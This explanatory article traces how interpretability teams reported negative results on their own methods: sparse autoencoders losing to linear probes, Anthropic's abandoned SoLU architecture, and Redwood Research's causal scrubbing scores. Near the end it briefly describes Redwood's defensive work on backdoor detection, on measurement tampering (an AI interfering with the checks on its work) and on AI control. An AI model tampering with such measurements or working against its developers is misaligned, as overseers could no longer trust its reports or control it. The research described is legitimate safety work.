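# Interpretability teams that report negative results on their own methods

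## What interpretability teams claim, and what counts as a negative result on one's own method

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model arrives at its outputs. It is needed because engineers build neural networks by writing a training procedure, which sets billions of numerical weights that nobody chose. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the mechanisms those weights implement. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

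Several leading teams have published evidence against methods they had invented or promoted. In the best-known case, from March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders, which their team had spent much of its effort on, did worse than a far simpler classifier at detecting harmful requests.

Four organisations produced most of these reports. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has an interpretability team that publishes on its website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a mechanistic interpretability team that includes Neel Nanda, one of the field's best-known researchers. Redwood Research is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of advanced AI. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, tests models for deceptive behaviour and has also done basic interpretability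 research.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called an activation. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the list has 12,288 entries and passes through 96 layers, according to *An Intuitive Explanation of Sparse Autoencoders*. One can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each entry. In some layers, each entry is the output of one neuron, a unit that adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple non-linear function.

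Some neurons stand for one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a concept that the model represents, usually assumed to correspond to a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any single neuron. *Explaining Taking Features Out of Superposition* gives the example of a model that produces the word "prince" because its activation is the sum of 2 times a "royal" direction, 0.5 times a "male" direction and 3 times a "young" direction. Researchers have never settled on a firm definition of a feature.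 Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three candidates in *Toy Models of Superposition* and did not commit to any. The following spring, the team wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) that "we don't really know what a 'feature' is", although its research agenda depended on the idea.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. For example, two neurons could store three features whose directions are evenly spaced around a circle: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature back, we multiply the activation by that feature's direction entry by entry, add the products, and replace a negative total with zero. If an input contains only A, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). The totals are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so we read back A at full strength and nothing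 for B or C. If A and B occur together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and we get 0.5 for each, which identifies the right features at half their strength. If all three occur together, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and we can't recover any of them.

The scheme works as long as features are sparse, meaning few occur at once. It also makes neurons polysemantic. For example, the first neuron's output changes when any of the three features is present.

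Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data to see whether training alone produces superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. When a network had two dimensions for five features and the features were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more of them and tolerated some interference between them. This showed superposition in networks of a few dozen units, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of it would carry over to real models.

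### The sparse autoencoder

If real models do use superposition, one way to undo it is to search for a large set of directions such that every activation is the sum of just a few of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a set, called a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues define it as follows, for an activation $x$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

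$$L = \text{average over the data of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first line, the encoder, multiplies the activation by a table of weights $W_e$, and the function ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The output, $f$, lists the strength of each latent. A latent is one unit of the SAE, and researchers hope that it matches one feature. (Anthropic calls the units themselves features, which can be confusing.) The second line, the decoder, multiplies each latent's direction, a column of $W_d$, by its strength and adds the results to produce $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of the activation. The $b$ terms are constant offsets that the SAE learns along with the weights.

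Training adjusts all these numbers to make the loss $L$ small. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all the strengths times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, an SAE could copy its input, because it usually has more latents than the activation has numbers. Bricken and colleagues worked on a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, each on 8 billion activations.

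In a small example, the activation is (3, 4) and three latents have decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The offsets are zero, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the encoder's rows of weights are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying each row by the activation gives −1, −2 and 5, which ReLU turns into 0, 0 and 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). This reconstruction is perfect, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Another encoder could represent the same activation with the first two latents, at strengths 3 and 4. That reconstruction is also perfect, but the penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Training therefore favours using one active latent. It also favours slightly understating that latent's strength, because lowering it from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error and reduces the penalty by 0.005.

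This arithmetic doesn't measure meaning. Suppose the model keeps "royal" in the first direction and "young" in the second, and the text involves both. The loss on that input would still be lower with the single blended latent, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. *An Intuitive Explanation of Sparse Autoencoders* points out that readable latents are a side effect of training for sparsity and reconstruction. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) describe the common way to name latents after training, which is to collect the texts on which a latent is active and ask a language model what they have in common.

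### Judging success without a list of true features

A researcher who builds a toy network chooses its features and can check a method's results against them. Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model. In 2024, Google DeepMind's team gave this lack of a ground truth as one reason the science of SAEs was hard to advance.

Anthropic's team had already tried to get around the problem. In May 2023 it proposed defining features as the simplest factorisation of the activations, meaning the one whose dictionary and strengths together take the least information to write down. The idea worked on synthetic data. When the researchers projected sparse signals into 32 dimensions and plotted reconstruction error against total information, the curve "bounced" where the dictionary had the correct number of entries. But Bricken and colleagues reported that October that, on a real language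 model, total information did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed or how sparsely they fired. They wrote that they were to some extent "wandering in the dark", and they fell back on several rougher signs, including reading examples by hand and counting how often latents were active.

Good labels also turned out to be weak evidence. As a control, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a transformer (the type of network behind language models) whose weights they had randomised, erasing what it had learned. They had Claude describe each latent and predict from the description where the latent would be active. The median score was higher for the random network than for the trained one, so a team that ran only this test could have drawn the wrong conclusion in good faith. Many of the random network's latents each fired on a single token, which made them trivially easy to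 describe. Human grading favoured the trained network, and so did a test in which Claude judged which words a latent would make more likely. Median accuracy on that test was 74 per cent for the trained network and 50 per cent, the level of guessing, for the random one.

By May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues had applied the method to one of Anthropic's commercial models, but they still had no "gold-standard method" for assessing a dictionary (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. The most demanding test they list is whether a method can compete with the alternatives on a real task that wasn't chosen to suit it.

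### The linear probe

Such a test needs a downstream task, one that can be stated without mentioning interpretability, and a baseline, the simpler or cheaper method that the new one has to beat. For work on activations the usual baseline is the linear probe. A researcher chooses a property in advance, for example whether a request is harmful, collects examples labelled yes or no, runs them through the model and records the activations. Training then finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

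$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

is close to 1 on the "yes" examples and close to 0 on the others.

A probe's weights $w$ pick out one direction in activation space, as an SAE latent does, but finding them takes a small fraction of the compute. If an SAE has isolated the concept of a harmful request, a classifier that uses only one or a few latents should do about as well as a probe that uses the whole activation. Researchers score both on the same unseen examples, often by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation.

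Sharkey and colleagues note that probes depend on carefully chosen data and detect correlations that the model may not use in its computation. Tests therefore often include out-of-distribution (OOD) examples, which differ in kind from the training data and expose a probe that relies on accidental patterns in the training set. A probe also finds only concepts that somebody has thought to label, while an SAE needs no labels, so SAEs that lose to probes on labelled concepts might still find concepts nobody had thought of. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks does not count a probe as an interpretability technique when its user treats it purely as a classifier and never examines the direction it found.

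The choice of baseline can decide the outcome. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for settings in which SAEs would help with probing. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recalled repeatedly seeing promising gains from SAEs that disappeared after they searched hard for a strong baseline. They also admitted that they had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines.

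### Papers and lab-meeting notes

Much of this record appeared outside journals and conferences. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* are collections of short notes, and the team asks readers to treat them like remarks a colleague might share "for a few minutes at a lab meeting, rather than a mature paper". The same request appears in the May 2023 and June 2026 issues. Google DeepMind's team modeled its own progress updates on them. It introduced the first, in 2024, as a mixture of early results, replications and negative results that did not yet meet its bar for a paper, and it expected some of them to be wrong. *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, which Nanda, Conmy and colleagues maintain, lists the March 2025 post as number 2 in the series.

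The lower bar for informal updates lets teams publish findings too small for a paper. In January 2024 Anthropic suggested "ghost grads", a change to the loss meant to reduce the number of latents that never activate. Within months, Google DeepMind reported in its first update that the suggestion did worse than the existing remedy, and that a modified version was competitive. Such notes have usually been checked less than papers, and negative ones deserve the same caution as positive ones.

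### Limitations, contrary results and decisions to stop

A self-reported negative result is evidence, published by a method's developers or promoters, that the method fails at something it was meant to do. Some statements that sound like admissions of failure do not meet this definition.

Teams often state a limitation in the same document as the claim. When Templeton (2026) and 25 co-authors reissued *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May 2026, they wrote in the abstract that their set of features was incomplete and that they lacked rigorous methods for evaluating whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. Readers need to know this, but the team still makes the claim, and such a general caveat doesn't test any specific prediction.

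A contrary result is different because it comes from a later test that the method could have passed. One example is the information measure's failure on real activations. Kantamneni and colleagues reported another in a follow-up to their own earlier post, calling the new results "substantially more negative". Teams can make such reports easier to trust by saying beforehand what would count against their method. Anthropic's researchers did this in May 2023. They wrote that their large study of dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, would either find superposition in real models or move them significantly against the approach.

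A team's decision to stop a line of work is about how to use people and time. It can follow from a contrary result, but also from finding something more promising, so it is weaker evidence about the method than it looks. In the March 2025 post, Smith and colleagues reported both a contrary result, that linear probes had outperformed SAEs, and a decision, that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They also said they did not think SAEs were useless. Other teams went on using them, and in June 2026 researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme called SAEs "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors".

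### Counting the delay

The delay is the time between publishing a claim and publishing the evidence against it. Anthropic proposed the information measure in May 2023 and reported its failure on 4 October, about five months later. A caveat published with the claim has a delay of zero, so including caveats in an average would make any team look quick.

Whose method SAEs are depends on where one starts the history. Lee Sharkey and others tried them on language models in a 2022 interim report, which Anthropic's team credited in spring 2023. Anthropic then published two large papers on SAEs. Between those papers, Google DeepMind published its first progress update, which listed scaling SAEs as one of its team's two main goals.

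| Start of the count | Date | Delay to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report by Lee Sharkey and others | 2022 | more than two years |
| Bricken and colleagues | 4 October 2023 | 17 months |
| First progress update from Google DeepMind | spring 2024 | about a year |
| Templeton and colleagues | 21 May 2024 | 10 months |

The delay before a negative result should be counted from the date of the claim that the result contradicts. The central claim of Bricken and colleagues was that latents are more monosemantic than neurons, and losing to linear probes does not contradict it. But they also listed monitoring a network for a specific feature among the things that a good decomposition would allow, so October 2023 is a defensible starting date for a failure to detect harmful requests. To measure how readily a team reports negative results on its own method, it is better to count from that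 team's own public commitment, which gives about a year for Google DeepMind. Both counts rely on publication dates, and a team may have known of a failure for months before publishing it.

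## 2022 to 2023: Anthropic proposes a more readable architecture, then gives it up

Before Anthropic's interpretability team turned to sparse autoencoders, it tried to build language models whose neurons would be readable from the start. In *Softmax Linear Units*, published on 27 June 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed a small change to the transformer that they hoped would give more features a neuron of their own. Because Anthropic designs the models it studies, the team reasoned that it could choose a design that is easier to interpret. It also expected superposition to be easier to prevent during training than to undo afterwards.

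The team had reverse-engineered small transformers that contained no neurons, but despite considerable effort it had made very little progress on the first layer of neurons in any model.

### The softmax linear unit

The proposal concerned the activation function, the non-linear step that turns a neuron's total input $x$ into its output. Many transformers use one called GeLU, which is roughly $x$ times sigmoid(1.7$x$). The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that neuron's own total. The softmax linear unit (SoLU) replaces it with a softmax, which depends on the totals of all the neurons in the layer:

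$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x * \text{softmax}(x), \qquad \text{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of totals, and the star means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The softmax values add up to 1, so when one neuron's share rises, the others' shares fall.

Elhage and colleagues gave three examples for a layer of four neurons. With totals of (4, 1, 4, 1), each 4 gets a share of about 0.48 and each 1 a share of about 0.02, so the output is roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). Totals of (4, 0, 0, 0) come out almost unchanged, but (1, 1, 1, 1), which is the same amount of activity spread over four neurons, shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature therefore keeps its strength if it has its own neuron and loses most of it if it is spread over many.

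On its own, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but models using it performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The team solved this problem by adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU, a standard step that rescales a list of numbers to a fixed spread. With the LayerNorm, SoLU models performed like ordinary models between 5 per cent smaller and 5 per cent larger, at every size up to 50 billion parameters.

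### The blinded test

To test whether the neurons were easier to read, Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes, from 1 layer to 64. They drew 60 neurons at random from each of the ten models. Three of the paper's authors judged the neurons without knowing which model each came from.

For each neuron, a judge typically had one to two minutes to look for a pattern in 20 passages of text on which the neuron fired strongly, with the firings highlighted. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest firings.

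In the models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 to about 60 per cent. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33 to 42 per cent, a difference of about five neurons out of the 60 from each model, which chance could easily produce. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the benefit shrank. One of their guesses was that neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

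Hiding the source of each neuron kept the authors from favouring their own models, but they still had to decide what counted as a single category. One judge accepted about 20 per cent of the ordinary neurons, and the other two accepted about 40 per cent. All three accepted about 60 per cent of the SoLU neurons. From their discussion afterwards, it seemed that the stricter judge had been less willing to ignore weak firings.

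The team also made discoveries with SoLU models that it had not managed with ordinary ones. It found a neuron that fires on text in base64 (a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits), and three separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. The base64 neuron was in a model with only one layer, so the researchers could check their interpretation against the neuron's direct effect on the output. As expected, the neuron made more base64 text more likely.

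### What the LayerNorm may have hidden

Elhage and colleagues had added the LayerNorm because they thought it would improve training, but they came to suspect that it restored performance partly by allowing superposition again. LayerNorm subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying every number by the same positive amount doesn't change the result.

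Suppose one input gives totals of (4, 0, 0, 0) and another gives (1, 1, 0, 0). SoLU turns them into about (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), so the first vector is about seven times as long as the second. LayerNorm then produces (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which are equally long. Later layers therefore receive the spread-out feature at full strength, even though it was barely visible before the LayerNorm.

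Elhage and colleagues put the same point algebraically:

$$\text{LN}(x * \text{softmax}(x)) = \text{LN}(x * e^{x})$$

The LayerNorm cancels out the softmax's denominator, through which neurons suppress one another. The exponential still exaggerates the largest totals, but the suppression doesn't affect the model's output. It changes only the activations before the LayerNorm, which are the ones the judges had looked at.

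As a rough check, one author sorted about a thousand examples of a neuron firing that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of the body. After the LayerNorm, the weak firings were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The sorting wasn't blinded, so it was open to bias, though the team thought the effect was too striking to be an accident. In a separate control, a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, which showed that LayerNorm also accounted for some of the gain in readability.

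Elhage and colleagues warned that SoLU made some features easier to find but might have made others harder to find, and that a researcher who looked only at SoLU activations could get "a false sense that one understands all the features". They still considered SoLU an improvement because they understood more neurons than before.

The team later added a caveat to the paper's web page. The caveat mentions work from October 2023, so it can't be much older than that. In it, the team said it had become "more pessimistic about this metric", the share of neurons that pass a quick inspection. Further experiments had made the team doubt that a neuron with clean strong firings is also clean when it fires weakly, at least in models designed to have clean strong firings. SoLU was such a design, so this makes the rise from 35 to 60 per cent less convincing.

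### The reversal

Later in 2022, Anthropic's team listed three ways to deal with superposition: build models without it, extract features from an ordinary model after training (as SAEs do), or combine the two. Researchers elsewhere began to use SoLU models. *Neuron to Graph*, published in May 2023, tested an automatic method for describing neurons on a six-layer SoLU model. The researchers called such models an "ideal test-bed" because more of their neurons represent a single feature.

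In *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Anthropic's team wrote that it was now focusing on dictionary learning and that scattered experiments had persuaded it there would be no easy solution to superposition. The team did not report that the architectural approach had failed.

On 4 October 2023, Bricken and colleagues called the approach of training models without superposition "more fundamentally non-viable". They had expected such models to perform worse, perhaps too much worse for practical use, but still to be very useful for research. So they trained models to have sparse activations, in the extreme case with only one neuron active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but many neurons still had no clean interpretation.

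A related idea had also failed. Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, had earlier trained small networks on an artificial task and found that some solutions had strongly polysemantic neurons and others had strongly monosemantic ones, with equal loss. This suggested that researchers might steer training towards the readable solutions without increasing the loss. Later work on more realistic tasks indicated that the equal loss was peculiar to the original task.

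### One neuron and four features

Bricken and colleagues explained the failure with an example small enough to work out by hand. A model has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Every input contains exactly one of four features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines the next token. We can assume all four are equally common. The loss is cross-entropy, which is standard for language models and equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token.

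If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly for a quarter of the inputs, at a loss of 0. For the rest, it can only give B, C and D a probability of one third each, at a loss of ln 3, or 1.10. The average is

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 0 + \tfrac{3}{4} \ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model gives A and B a probability of one half each when it fires, and C and D one half each when it doesn't. The loss is ln 2, about 0.69, on every input. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two unrelated things.

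This neuron is polysemantic without superposition. In superposition, a researcher who knows the feature directions can usually work out which feature is present. Here the model has merged A and B and doesn't represent the difference between them, so no method could separate them. Eliminating superposition removes one cause of polysemantic neurons, but a model with too few neurons for its features can still perform better by merging features than by leaving some out.

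The result depends on how common the features are. If A occurred half the time and the others a sixth of the time each, a neuron for A alone would do better, with a loss of 0.55 against 0.61 for a neuron that fires on A and B. A yes-or-no neuron helps most when it fires on about half the inputs. Most features of language are far rarer than that, so the example is a reasonable guide to real models in this respect. Bricken and colleagues argued that the example also applies to larger layers. If only one neuron fires at a time, we can look at just that neuron and the inputs on which it fires, and merging features can still lower the loss.

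The result also depends on the loss. With squared error in place of cross-entropy, both arrangements have a loss of exactly 0.5, so training does not favor either. Language models train on cross-entropy, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not make them fully monosemantic. They did not expect the same problem in an SAE, which trains on squared error, so the argument also supported switching to SAEs.

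### How much of the evidence the team published

Anyone can check the one-neuron example in a few minutes, but the experiments are harder to judge because the passage on architectural approaches gives no measurements from the sparse models, such as how many of their neurons were polysemantic. The list of author contributions credits Brian Chen with running the experiments and finding the example, under the heading "Development of Intuition & Negative Results".

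Chen and Chris Olah, who has led much of Anthropic's interpretability research, gave more detail three months later in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024. They described two one-layer models trained to have sparse activations. In the first, a neuron that rarely fired responded mainly to "it's", to "and/", and to "many of" or "some of". No other neuron indicated which of these was present, but the model still made sensible predictions for each by combining this neuron with the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. The information that distinguished the phrases had moved into the residual stream, where it was harder to study.

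For the second model, Chen and Olah blocked that route by replacing the residual stream with the output of the neuron layer. This badly hurt performance, but they still found a polysemantic neuron. It fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy", and no other neuron was active to distinguish the two. The model predicted words like "was" and "had" when the neuron fired weakly and "acy" when it fired strongly.

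A single neuron can represent several features in this way because the output layer can respond differently to different strengths. In Chen and Olah's illustration, strengths of 1, 2 and 3 stand for features A, B and C, and the model scores these features as $x$, $3x - 3$ and $5x - 8$, where $x$ is the strength. At strength 1 the scores are 1, 0 and −3, so A wins. At strength 2 they are 2, 3 and 2, so B wins, and at strength 3 they are 3, 6 and 7, so C wins. The researchers thought this would be even harder to work with than ordinary superposition.

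These are individual neurons from very small models, so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites the January note as a case of non-linear representation. But its author knew of no concrete demonstration that neurons in real models are polysemantic for reasons other than superposition, and thought superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity researchers see.

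### Fifteen months, and a successor ready

The reversal came a little over 15 months after the SoLU paper. Anthropic published the warning about LayerNorm without delay, but took about 19 months to publish the fuller account of the failed experiments. The May 2023 update showed that the team's attention had moved, but readers didn't learn why until five months later.

The explanation eventually appeared as one subsection of a long paper about SAEs. Admitting the failure carried fairly little risk by then, because the team had a replacement and the failure helped to explain why it was needed. A researcher who looked up SoLU could also easily miss the explanation. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) still repeats the headline result from 2022, that SoLU increases the share of interpretable neurons without sacrificing performance. In their survey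 of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues write that SoLU's main limitation is that superposition still gets through LayerNorm.

Other researchers have since returned to designing models for readability. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) mainly constrained the weights, whereas Anthropic's experiments had constrained the activations. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero. The parts of the network needed for a simple Python task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. In one closely examined circuit, which closes a quotation with the right kind of quote mark, only some units responded to a single thing across all the training data. Gao and colleagues consider such models extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to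 match the most capable ones, but the models can serve as the kind of research tool that Anthropic's team had hoped to build.

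## 2022 to 2024: Redwood Research and Apollo Research test their own explanations

Anthropic's judges had counted a neuron as interpretable when one description fitted its strongest firings. An explanation of a mechanism, or how several parts of a model work together to produce a behaviour, is harder to check by eye. In 2022 researchers mostly supported such explanations with evidence chosen case by case. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues published in December 2022, proposed a general test that gives an explanation a single score.

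### How causal scrubbing works

Suppose a small network takes three numbers as input. According to our hypothesis, part A of the network checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D combines them and is true if either check succeeds. The third number and another part, C, are irrelevant. If we are right, we can replace A's activation with one from a different input that gives the same answer to A's check, and the network should perform as well as before. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all at the same time:

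1. Draw a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7). The correct answer for this input is the one we will use for scoring.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. D should be true for the reference input, so draw another input for which D should also be true, say (2, 9, 1).
3. For this second input, A should be false and B true. Take A's activation from any input whose first number is 3 or less, such as (1, 7, 8), and B's from any input whose second number is above 3, such as (0, 4, 6).
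4. Fill in everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis from random inputs. This includes C, and also the second and third numbers that go into A.
5. Run the rest of the network on this patchwork and record the loss. Repeat with new draws and take the average.

All of the original numbers can be replaced, but D should still be true. If A also depends on the third number, the random values will sometimes change A's output, and the loss will rise.

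The team took the replacements from real inputs because the usual alternatives, setting an activation to zero or to its average, can put a network in a state that never occurs in normal use. A drop in performance is then hard to interpret. The score is the share of the loss that the scrubbed network recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

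Here $L_{\text{original}}$ is the loss of the untouched network and $L_{\text{baseline}}$ is the loss when the relevant information has been destroyed.

### The parenthesis checker

Redwood first tried the test on an explanation from its own earlier, unpublished work on a three-layer transformer. The model classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". It was right on 99.99 per cent of random strings.

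The explanation concerned three attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Two supposedly check that the string begins with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones, and the third checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero. The explanation also described how the heads obtain this information.

The scrubbed model recovered 93 per cent of the loss when the hypothesis specified only the roles of the three heads. Adding the account of how the first two heads work reduced this to 88 per cent, adding the account of the third head instead reduced it to 84 per cent, and adding both reduced it to 72 per cent. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so a fall was to be expected, and the full version combined activations from as many as 51 inputs. Redwood Research concluded that the claims were "reasonably, but not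 completely, accurate".

The 72 per cent is less reassuring than it sounds, because the scrubbed model did worse than a model that ignored its input would have. The original model had a loss of 0.0003, the scrubbed model 1.22 and the baseline 4.30. The baseline is so high because the team got it by shuffling the labels, and a very confident model gets a large loss for each wrong answer. About 26 per cent of the strings were balanced, so always giving a 26 per cent chance of "balanced" would produce a loss of only 0.57.

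After publication, a member of the team acknowledged this in a comment and apologised for omitting the comparison. He still thought the explanation was meaningful, because the scrubbed model's outputs contained useful information and he expected a simple recalibration to bring its loss well below that of the constant guess. With the constant guess as the baseline, though, the 93 per cent becomes 48 per cent and the 72 per cent becomes roughly minus 113 per cent.

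The score was also little help in finding errors. In an earlier version of the hypothesis, the first two heads only compared the numbers of opening and closing parentheses and didn't check how the string began. That version scored 88 per cent, and the score gave no sign of the missing check.

### Induction heads

The team's second case was Anthropic's published explanation of how transformers continue a repeated sequence, which Anthropic called induction. For example, when a text has already contained "Dursley" and reaches "Durs" again, a good prediction is "ley". In Anthropic's explanation, a head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so the first "ley" carries a record of "urs". At the second "urs", a later head (the induction head) attends to "ley" because it carries that record, and copies it.

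In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the Redwood team tested a similar hypothesis on a two-layer model with attention heads but no layers of neurons. On text where induction tends to help, the model's loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received a different text, leaving a gap of 0.053 to recover.

An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens, then copies values from the tokens that match. Under the standard account, the query and the value should depend only on the token itself, and the key should depend only on the token before it. Scrubbing the three separately recovered 51 per cent for the query, 90 per cent for the value and 79 per cent for the key. Scrubbing them together recovered 35 per cent.

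The team then revised the hypothesis five times, using the scores as a guide:

| Hypothesis | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Allows for the average attention that all first-layer heads pay to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Also leaves several first-layer heads unscrubbed | 91% |
| Instead treats three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |
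| Also distinguishes typical from atypical behaviour of the head that looks at the previous token | 89% |

The fourth row has the highest score, but the team wasn't satisfied with it. Leaving a head unscrubbed means making no claim about how it works, and a hypothesis that everything matters would always score 100 per cent. The hypotheses in the last two rows score slightly lower but explain more. Causal scrubbing doesn't measure how specific a hypothesis is, so its score is useful only alongside a separate judgement of that.

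Some of the researchers who wrote Anthropic's paper on induction heads guessed the 35 per cent result roughly correctly when Redwood's researchers described the experiment to them. Specialists apparently knew that the standard account was far from complete, at least for a model like this one.

### What the scores meant

Low scores were hard to interpret, and a wrong hypothesis could score high. The original post warned that causal scrubbing can't tell apart two features that always occur together in the data, and that it may pass a hypothesis that leaves out something important. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (March 2023) demonstrated false positives caused by errors that cancel. If the swaps lower the loss by 0.1 on half the inputs and raise it by 0.1 on the other half, the average doesn't change and the hypothesis scores 100 per cent, even though the swaps changed the loss on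 every input. Redwood supplied the software and computing resources for the study.

A few months after publishing the method, Redwood Research's Buck Shlegeris, who had led the work, commented under the post that his "biggest regret" was thinking he knew how to interpret the numbers. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95 per cent as basically correct, but he couldn't say whether one that scored 50 per cent was mostly right with some minor factors missing, or basically wrong. He called this "a substantial mistake on my part" and credited colleagues, including Tao Lin, who had repeatedly raised the problem.

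In a comment written a few months after the December 2022 post, Shlegeris said the team had begun to see how incomplete its explanations were "around November last year" (November 2022), when it started the causal scrubbing experiments. The team therefore knew about the low scores before it published them. Shlegeris later became less confident in the method used to measure the explanations, which made him less sure of the bad results as well as the good ones. In November he had considered the explanations "seriously, problematically incomplete", but by the time of the comment he was "much more agnostic". He thought they might be good enough for use in AI safety, or so incomplete as to be basically useless.

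His remedy was to judge explanations by what people could do with them. Researchers could still use causal scrubbing to search for explanations, but they would measure success with a practical task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail or telling apart two mechanisms that produce the same output. He compared this with language models, which developers train to predict web text but judge largely by how well they write. Google DeepMind's team ran this kind of test on sparse autoencoders in March 2025.

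### Redwood leaves interpretability

The December post had predicted that causal scrubbing would be a big part of the team's future interpretability work, but within months the team was giving up interpretability. Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who was another of the method's authors, described how this happened in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (January 2026). Around December 2022, during a week's break in a training programme that Redwood was running, Shlegeris asked himself whether mechanistic interpretability was worth so much of the team's effort, and grew much more pessimistic. One reason was the scores. Another was that the practical uses the team considered could often be achieved more easily without a human-readable explanation.

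In the first half of 2023 Redwood looked for problems where access to a model's activations should give an advantage over just watching its behaviour. One project tried to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that change what a model does. The team began with complicated methods, some related to causal scrubbing, and was slow to discover that simple baselines did better. It then built a benchmark for measurement tampering, in which an AI interferes with the measurements people use to check its work, and simple methods again did better than expected. Later that year the team moved to AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm even if they are working against their developers.

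In a later review of the original post, Shlegeris wrote that its core contribution was "to produce negative results about interpretability". He was glad the results had led Redwood to stop and wished it had never started. He also thought the results had little influence on anyone else, partly because causal scrubbing is annoying to implement and makes a researcher's explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that some people had used causal scrubbing. He had tested published explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic, and they had held up quite well. The method can therefore give a good explanation a good score, at least for a small network trained on one mathematical task.

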